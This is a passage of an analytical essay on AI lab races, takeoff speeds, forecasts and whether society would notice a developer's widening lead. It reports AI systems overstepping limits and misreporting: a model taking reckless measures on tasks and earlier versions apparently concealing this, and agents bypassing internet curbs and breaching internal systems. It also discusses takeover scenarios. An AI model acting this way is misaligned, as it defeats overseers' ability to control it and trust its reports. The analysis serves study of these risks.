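where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates.

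| Situation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Time to AI beyond human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 5% | 84% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 5% | 0% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race with more safety research | 75% | 25% | 0% | 16 months | 54% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 5% | 95% | 69 months | 6% |

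In Gan's model, labs facing more competition give less compute to customers. They can't cut compute for safety because the model fixes its share. If a regulator raises that share to 25%, the labs leave no compute for customers and speed up their research, which cancels part of the safety gain.

Gan chose κ to produce the 50% figure for three labs, so that figure is an input. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

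Labs would probably be less willing to abandon their customers than they are in the model, which doesn't count revenue from services. Developers need that revenue to pay for chips, and one that stopped serving customers would soon lose investors too. This limits how much compute they can shift to research during a race, at least while they depend on sales.

Complete spillovers would have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Gan acknowledges that in practice publication takes time, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

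### Giving up part of a lead

A leader can also use its lead to slow down without falling behind. A developer that is four months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be three and a half months ahead if its rivals don't speed up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer gives up about 9% growth during the pause. At ten times that pace, it would give up growth by a factor of 2.4, but its lead would still shrink by only two weeks.

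OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped more training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In November its best model still ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI seems to have kept its place near the front despite the pauses, though nobody outside the company can tell how much further ahead it would have been without them.

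Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This protects Anthropic from pausing and letting a less careful rival take the lead. But if the top developers are level and all follow such a rule, none of them will pause, however dangerous their models are. Developers also can't see one another's internal models, so a company may not know whether its lead is significant.

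Gan's model suggests that a pause by one company would reduce the danger, but by much less than a shared rule. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut their research shares from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a shared rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

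A longer lead gives a developer more room to slow down and be careful. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. It also predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a reckless developer with the same lead could overpower everyone else.

### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

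The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it would let its holder "achieve complete world domination", whether or not the holder uses it. His argument that one project could gain such an advantage relies heavily on a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, describes a crossover point at which AI contributes much of the effort to improve itself. After that, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and Bostrom expects further improvements to become easier. If the takeoff takes less time than the leader's lead, the leader finishes before anyone else has properly started.

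Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a gradual takeoff could have the same result. For the sake of argument, he accepts AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Under that assumption, he gives at least a 30% chance that some AI project could take over the world if it tried.

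Kokotajlo starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. He concludes that a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should be enough.

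Kokotajlo argues that a project can pull ahead even if, as critics usually object, it can't produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. It can use everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most knowledge. He adds that it has to avoid leaks for only a few years. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

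Other countries or companies could form a coalition and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo doubts that they could share AI research as easily as countries trade goods, because he thinks progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. His argument is less convincing if progress depends mostly on compute, since a coalition could pool its chips. He adds that a successful coalition would count as a project that could gain a decisive advantage, and that only a few people would control even a broad coalition.

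A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that his argument had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which also help the follower, the lead in secret ideas grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

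Suppose the leader has secret ideas that would take the follower three years to match. If public research makes everyone progress ten times as fast and the leader finds no new secrets, the follower can match them in less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo now thinks this effect makes a decisive advantage less likely if many projects share in the progress. He still thinks one is plausible if a single company does about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

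However, a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. If it does, a shorter lead in time doesn't necessarily make the leader weaker. A weapon the follower can't counter is just as dangerous whether it takes three years or four months to copy, provided the leader can build and use it first. Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on ideas might be better.

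Another commenter pointed out that an advantage in software has to turn into some other kind of capability before it becomes a strategic threat. A developer with far better AI would still need factories, weapons or control of other people's systems, and getting these could take longer than the lead lasts. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of its government through lobbying and activism, with help from its AI, so it wouldn't have to fight.

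Forethought describes a slower route, in which the leading country outgrows the others without attacking them. It concludes that this could happen only if the country worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. Other countries would see its economy growing faster than theirs and could respond. A company that kept its best models and discoveries to itself would give its rivals much less warning.

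## When society would notice

Other companies, governments and the public can respond to a widening lead only if they can see it. They can learn about it from what the leading developer chooses to reveal, or from effects outside the laboratories, such as new factories, lost jobs or faster economic growth. Some of these effects would take much longer to appear than others, and some wouldn't appear at all while the developer kept its best model to itself.

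### What would move first

The table lists the main signs in the rough order in which they would probably appear.

| Sign | What moves it | Could an unreleased model move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and electricity use | Plans for future models | Yes, but they show scale rather than ability |
| Revenue of AI companies | Customers paying for released models | No, except by improving the products on sale |
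| Scientific results and security incidents | A few uses of a very capable model | Yes |
| Political reaction | Incidents, warnings and fear of job losses | Yes, if people learn about the model |
| Businesses' use of AI, then employment | Products that fit into existing work | No |
| Productivity and world output | Reorganised work across many industries | Hardly |

Chip orders and electricity demand would be the first signs, because developers plan their data centres a year or more ahead, but they are a poor guide to how capable the resulting models are. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. If those were Nvidia GB200s, they drew about 209 megawatts. The local grid operator could measure that load, but couldn't tell whether the chips were training a record-breaking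 model or answering customers' questions.

Science and security can change early because a single use of a model may be enough to affect them. OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematical results are unusually good evidence about a hidden model, since outsiders can check a proof without access to the system that found it. A computer break-in also leaves evidence, though the victim may not know that an AI system was responsible.

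Employment depends on the decisions of thousands of separate employers, and AI developers employ too few people to affect it themselves. Anthropic, for example, has roughly 5,300 employees and earns nearly $13 million a year for each of them. Any effect on jobs has to come through its customers. Young workers would probably feel it first, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Productivity may fall for a while, since businesses pay for new tools and retraining before they get much benefit.

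### Would the economy give a warning?

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one.

The word "slow" is misleading here. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which everybody would notice. Christiano claims that the world will already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrive.

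Christiano reasons that a worse version of any technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build it first. If slightly worse AI is almost as useful, it will transform the economy before the better version exists. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He has put about 30% on a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years.

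Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects very little economic warning, replied in 2021 that a small difference in technology can have a huge effect. The first version of AlphaFold contained many of the ideas behind AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods. Regulation can also hide progress. If a vaccine takes a day to design and a year to approve, an AI system that designs it in an hour barely speeds up its release. Yudkowsky mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

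Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano thinks this comparison is a weak guide to AI progress because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make each AI system useful. Yudkowsky answers that their efforts don't guarantee that useful intermediate designs exist. A few genetic changes were enough to produce an animal that could master many new fields at once, so AI developers might also stumble on a design with much broader abilities than the previous one.

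The disagreement affects what people should do now. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, anyone who expects a slow takeoff should work on being able to influence governments and companies as events unfold. Anyone who expects a fast one should focus on getting the technical details right beforehand, because a single developer may control the whole process.

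### How fast AI's share of output grows

Gradual technological progress could produce a sudden jump in economic statistics. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts out tiny, it can grow quickly for years with little effect on the total, then overtake the rest in a short time.

A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* replied with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly:

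world output = human output + AI output

Suppose AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, because total output then grows from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, and human output grew a little too. The economy had therefore already doubled in four years, as Christiano expects.

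The result changes if AI output grows faster. The table shows the model's results for other rates of AI output growth, assuming human output grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of world output a year before the first one-year doubling begins | AI's share when it begins | Growth of world output in the four years before it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 44% | 66% | 3.1× |
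| 3× | 25% | 49% | 2.2× |
| 4× | 11% | 33% | 1.7× |
| 10× | 1% | 11% | 1.3× |

In this model, takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition only if AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. At tenfold growth, AI accounts for about 1% of the economy a year before the explosive doubling begins. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 4.7-fold over a year and above the threshold. But one young company's revenue is a poor measure of total AI output, and its growth will probably slow as it gets larger.

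AI also can't replace people perfectly, which makes output an even worse measure of how far ahead a developer is. Suppose AI affects only half of what the world buys. If it makes that half ten times cheaper, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much overall, and if it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the money buys about twice as much. A thousandfold difference between two AI systems would therefore change measured output by only about 10%.

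### Decisive events before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo thinks people should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This might happen years before or after economic growth speeds up, because the abilities that matter for power may differ from those that matter for growth.

Cost is one reason for the difference. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces in many jobs to accelerate the whole economy, but a faction might need just one very capable system to gain political influence, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Factories also take years to build, while a political campaign or a war can be over sooner. In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market, so the economy couldn't benefit from it.

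Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European states directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. But the Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth didn't rise sharply until about 1850. Someone who watched only world output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison. It is also weakened by the fact that the conquests were highly visible to the people they affected.

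He would instead judge takeoff by five conditions in the period before the first possible point of no return. Takeoff is slower, in his sense, if

- smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophe
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are worried about the risks
- progress is spread over many projects
- the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways.

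These conditions are closer to what matters for safety than output is, but they are harder to measure. Kokotajlo accepts that his definition has no precise test. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there had been enough warning.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect society to change slowly even if AI improves very fast. They compare AI to electricity. A developer first has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations then have to restructure. Sometimes the law has to change too. A better model speeds up only part of this process. In his presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

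Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in not replacing it. Even simple changes in behaviour can take a long time. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the appropriate model automatically.

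This argument applies even if AI keeps advancing or starts to improve itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, and they don't expect a better design to remove those obstacles. In September 2025 they predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like the world of 2025.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will stay like earlier technologies. The first steam engines also changed little outside a few mines. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this, since they say their framework may need revision later. But they think nobody can usefully plan for that stage yet.

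If people are slow to adopt new models, the gap between a laboratory's best model and the ones most people use could become very wide without anyone hiding anything. Reasoning models took about 11 months to go from release to widespread use, and that delay alone would have left most users about a year behind the frontier. Any time the developer had kept the model to itself before release would add to the gap.

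Narayanan and Kapoor would find such a gap less worrying than Kokotajlo does, because they believe AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it. But a developer that uses a model for its own research has already deployed it. It doesn't have to persuade a hospital or change a law, and its employees know the technology better than anyone else. The obstacles to adoption are therefore weakest inside the developer, where AI could do most to widen the lead.

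Past forecasts give some support to their caution. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the next five years of AI technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. That is also a reason to treat any ordering of the signs as rough.

### Paying for chips or improving software

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck, distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact grows. How closely the two are linked depends on what drives the improvement.

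If developers improve AI by buying more chips, they need money from the rest of the economy. Better AI automates more tasks, the resulting revenue attracts investment, and the investment pays for better AI. A developer can spend more than it earns for a while by borrowing, but lenders eventually expect it to have paying customers. If AI improves this way, a system far beyond human experts would come after years of rapidly rising sales.

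Epoch AI expects this connection to strengthen once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Until then, smaller companies would notice their growth first, through higher chip prices, while the rest of the economy might notice very little.

If developers improve AI through software, there may be no such economic warning. With strong enough returns to research, a company could make its AI many times more capable using the chips it already had. Its electricity use would stay the same, and it might not hire anyone. Customers could keep using an older model that still seemed good to them.

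Even then, the company would have to pay its bills. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year slightly exceed its current revenue, so it couldn't stop serving customers for long. But it could keep its best model secret and sell the previous one. The length of the takeoff is therefore crucial. Six months of rapid software progress could be over before any contract came up for renewal, while a five-year takeoff would almost certainly need new chips and the revenue to pay for them.

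In practice, the two mechanisms operate together. A developer that has made its software more efficient usually still wants more chips, because each chip is now more valuable. The more chips it buys, the more evidence people outside the laboratory can see.

### How long developers kept models to themselves in 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to the system card Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, it gave its staff an early version on 24 February. The company first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour because it was worried the model might damage internal systems. Employees therefore used the model for six weeks before Anthropic published an account of what it could do.

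The gap lasted longer for most people. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work, because attackers could have used the same ability. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model.

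At the usual pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week delay hides less than two points of progress, well within the uncertainty of a single score. The delay for Mythos Preview probably hid more, since Anthropic says the model was a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. At ten times the usual pace, the same delay would hide about 17 points. That is more than a year of progress at the usual pace, and slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

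A much better internal model doesn't prove that AI has started to speed up research. In the first weeks, some employees believed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. According to the system card passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, these claims didn't hold up when Anthropic looked more closely. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind the model and attributed the gains to human research. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to make public, because the research details were sensitive.

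Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in the company's safety policy. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its employees' opinions.

*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic came to use the model broadly, often with more powers and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. On rare occasions, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to conceal that they had done so. Outsiders cannot watch for such behaviour while a company is using a model internally. A model with harmful aims could influence the design of its successors, or a small group could use a model to gain power, before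 outsiders knew that the model existed.

Outsiders also had an out-of-date picture of the risks. Anthropic published a risk report at about the time its staff began to use Mythos Preview, but the report didn't cover that model. The most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best the public could use but less capable than Mythos Preview.

The dates for GPT-6 Astra are less complete because OpenAI hasn't said when its own staff began using it. In its safety report, OpenAI says only that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before internal use. On 10 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the model but intended to release it eventually. The first outside organisations got access on 3 September, so the public knew about Astra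 at least 24 days before anyone outside OpenAI could use it.

OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which it hadn't done before. A company's internal models can therefore affect a public model long before the public gets anything comparable to those internal models.

These delays of weeks are much shorter than the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail. But they come from models that the companies chose to discuss, and a developer could hide a longer gap by not publishing a system card. METR's evaluators also saw signs of better internal models at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check how far ahead those were.

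### The signs in late 2026

AI companies' revenue has changed more than any other sign. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after growing about tenfold in 2025. It was approaching $45 billion by May and reached about $68 billion in the third quarter. Customers clearly find AI useful well before it can do everything a person can, as Christiano's argument requires. This is also consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, as long as the economy as a whole hardly changes.

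Society has hardly noticed so far. Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.07% of world output, which is too small to detect in the growth of the world economy even if every dollar represented something the world couldn't have produced without AI. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, but Christiano wouldn't expect it to have done so this early in a takeoff. The figures therefore can't yet settle his dispute with Yudkowsky.

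Spending on data centres has a larger effect than sales of AI services. It is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American output. If it grew by 70% to reach that level, as the largest cloud companies' budgets did, it rose by about $410 billion in a year, or roughly 0.4% of world output. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to other investments. Still, AI will probably show up in growth statistics as construction before it shows up as work done by machines, and anyone who confused the two would overestimate how widely AI had been adopted.

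Competition for chips has also affected other companies. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and it considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A university or start-up that rents computing power could notice the leaders' growth in its bills long before it noticed any change in the wider economy.

Security incidents became hard to ignore during the summer, when OpenAI's agents breached internal systems and Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus. Axios suggests that Astra's delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. Political reaction followed within weeks, before world output had sped up. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

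Company announcements were less informative. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Brockman said this was his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that people might not know whether a company had built AGI even after the fact.

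The warning looks better by Kokotajlo's conditions than by the output figures. There have been failures to learn from, and they have led companies to delay models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also within a few points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index in November, but that comparison covers only released models. If one of the three had a much better model in internal use, progress would already be more concentrated than the public rankings show.

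## Takeoff scenarios and the methods behind them

How much warning society gets depends on how long takeoff lasts, and published answers range from less than a year to several decades. Part of the disagreement is about when to start and stop the clock. Recent forecasts mostly use the AI Futures Project's milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
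- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) is an AI so good at research that its developer would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

### Models of compute and the economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is the starting point for much later work. It begins with a guess at how much training compute an AI would need to do all the cognitive work that people do, and how much less it would need to do the first 20%. In each simulated year, companies buy chips and pay for research, which raises effective compute and allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation then raises economic output and speeds up research, so companies can spend more the following year. The model estimates how long AI takes to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to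 doing all of them, and Davidson's median was about three years.

This result depends most on the size of the compute gap between those two points. Davidson's best guess was roughly 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing that gap takes four years, while crossing a hundredfold gap takes two. Help from AI shortens both times. Nobody has measured the gap, and it is hard to agree on what counts as 20% of cognitive work.

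The compute needed for full automation is also a guess, which forecasters have often based on the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted that human-level AI would arrive once computers had about as much processing power as a brain.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. Chips and research produce effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output. The planner foresees these effects and chooses the path that makes people best off over time. GATE therefore describes how much the world should invest under its assumptions, and companies may invest very different amounts. At its default settings, the best level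 of investment in AI is far above actual spending, so either investors are much too cautious or they have good reasons to doubt the assumptions.

The timing in GATE depends most on how much effective compute full automation requires. Growth before full automation also depends on how well automated work can make up for a shortage of work that only people can do.

### Simulations of a software explosion

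In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden published a simulation for Forethought in which AI takes over all AI research while the number of chips stays the same. They vary how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research (2 to 32 times), the returns to research, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They measure the outcome in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which includes the contribution from new chips. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

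The smaller of these bursts can happen without progress continuing to accelerate. If software normally supplies half of AI progress, three years of total progress is equivalent to six years of software progress, which would take nine months at eight times the old speed. Ten years of total progress would take two and a half years at that speed, so research would have to keep getting faster to fit it into one year. The initial speed-up therefore matters most for the smaller burst, and r for the larger one.

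Tadepalli objects to models that count research in interchangeable units, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's simulations, the results depended most on the rate of efficiency progress. No simulation produced an explosion when that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, while 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

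### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025 that follows the leading developer through three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and finally improves itself far beyond the human level. At each step, people, AI systems and experiments produce better software, which makes the AI a better coder and researcher. The model gives a range of dates for each milestone.

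The original version of the AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that changing one of them could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effort than the last.

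A small change in that parameter compounds quickly. Ten doublings would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of about six working years. If every doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. The model measures effort in effective compute instead of months, but the compounding works the same way. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand, but it leaves out detail that may matter.

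By August 2026, the model's creators had themselves lost some confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a developer's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

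Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have risen quickly. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The productivity gain therefore slightly more than doubled, from about 5 to 11 times what staff would produce without AI. METR collected these figures through informal polls and interviews, so they may be far too high.

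### The November 2026 update

The group changed its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this surprised them. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

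They all now expect a SAR in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Daniel Kokotajlo's previous figure was 23%. The group used several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive.

| Method | Expected date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
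| Extend the growth of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

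The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use evidence from Anthropic, so if its employees overestimate how much AI helps them or its benchmark scores overstate real progress, several of the dates would move later together.

The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the group discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. Under the August settings, this removes at least 96 of every 100 simulations, so the date comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to believe given how poorly AI models designed evaluations for METR, though Anthropic's internal models may have better judgement.

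The date also depends on how fast the speed-up has grown. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, the model's dates moved later. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means that AI's extra contribution grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. If that growth continued, progress would be nearly ten times as fast in November 2027. If the May figure had been 1.3, progress would be only about five times as fast by then.

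Others who have read the same evidence are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, developers had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are a few years away. The magazine quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much".

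### Extending trends and asking experts

Trend extrapolation requires fewer assumptions. A forecaster chooses a measure, estimates its growth rate and projects it forward. For example, Genewein and colleagues project that effective compute will grow tenfold a year, which gives a thousandfold increase in three years and a ten-billionfold increase in ten. They are much less certain how this would affect capability. Capability would grow linearly if each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor, and exponentially if it grew in proportion to compute.

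They also consider what would happen if spending on chips couldn't keep growing. Better hardware and algorithms could still cut the cost of running a given AI workload to about a quarter each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford what only the richest developers can do now, even if the best models had stopped improving.

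These results depend most on the assumed growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 if they keep doubling every 131 days, or in mid-2030 if they double every seven months, as METR first estimated.

Extrapolating revenue gives another estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, nearly the world's current annual output, around the end of 2031. If revenue tripled each year instead, it would take almost two years longer. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but points out that revenue trends often change and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI.

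Expert surveys use people's judgement instead of a calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and others. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. In late 2025, the experts gave about a 23% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave about a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

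Survey results probably depend most on how the milestone is defined. An expert may expect AI to automate coding by 2028 and still doubt that it will do every expert's job by 2040. Surveys also record what a group believes but not what evidence would change those beliefs, so their results are hard to update when a measurement such as METR's comes out.

### A takeoff worked out by hand

Gan's model of competing AI labs contains a takeoff model simple enough to work out with a calculator. It follows capability, F, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. If the leader spends half of its compute on capability research,

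progress per month = 0.0123 × m^F × 2^(t/12),

where t is the number of months since the start. At first, the leader covers 1.23% of the distance each month. The factor 2^(t/12) doubles the pace every year because the leader keeps adding chips. The factor m^F represents help from better AI. By the end, research is m times as fast as at the start with the same compute, so m is the research speed-up.

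Adding up progress from F = 0 to F = 1 gives the duration in months:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 4.68 × (1 − 1/m) ÷ ln m).

Gan sets m at 10. Then (1 − 0.1) ÷ 2.303 is 0.391, and multiplying by 4.68 gives 1.83. Adding 1 gives 2.83, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.5, so takeoff lasts 18 months. The table compares this with a low and a high value.

| Research speed-up (m) | First half of the distance | Second half | Total | Total without new chips |
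|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 19 months | 7 months | 26 months | 58 months |
| 10× | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100× | 11 months | 1 month | 12 months | 17 months |

If an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, TED-AI follows in mid-2029 with the high speed-up, around the start of 2030 with the middle one, and in the second half of 2030 with the low one.

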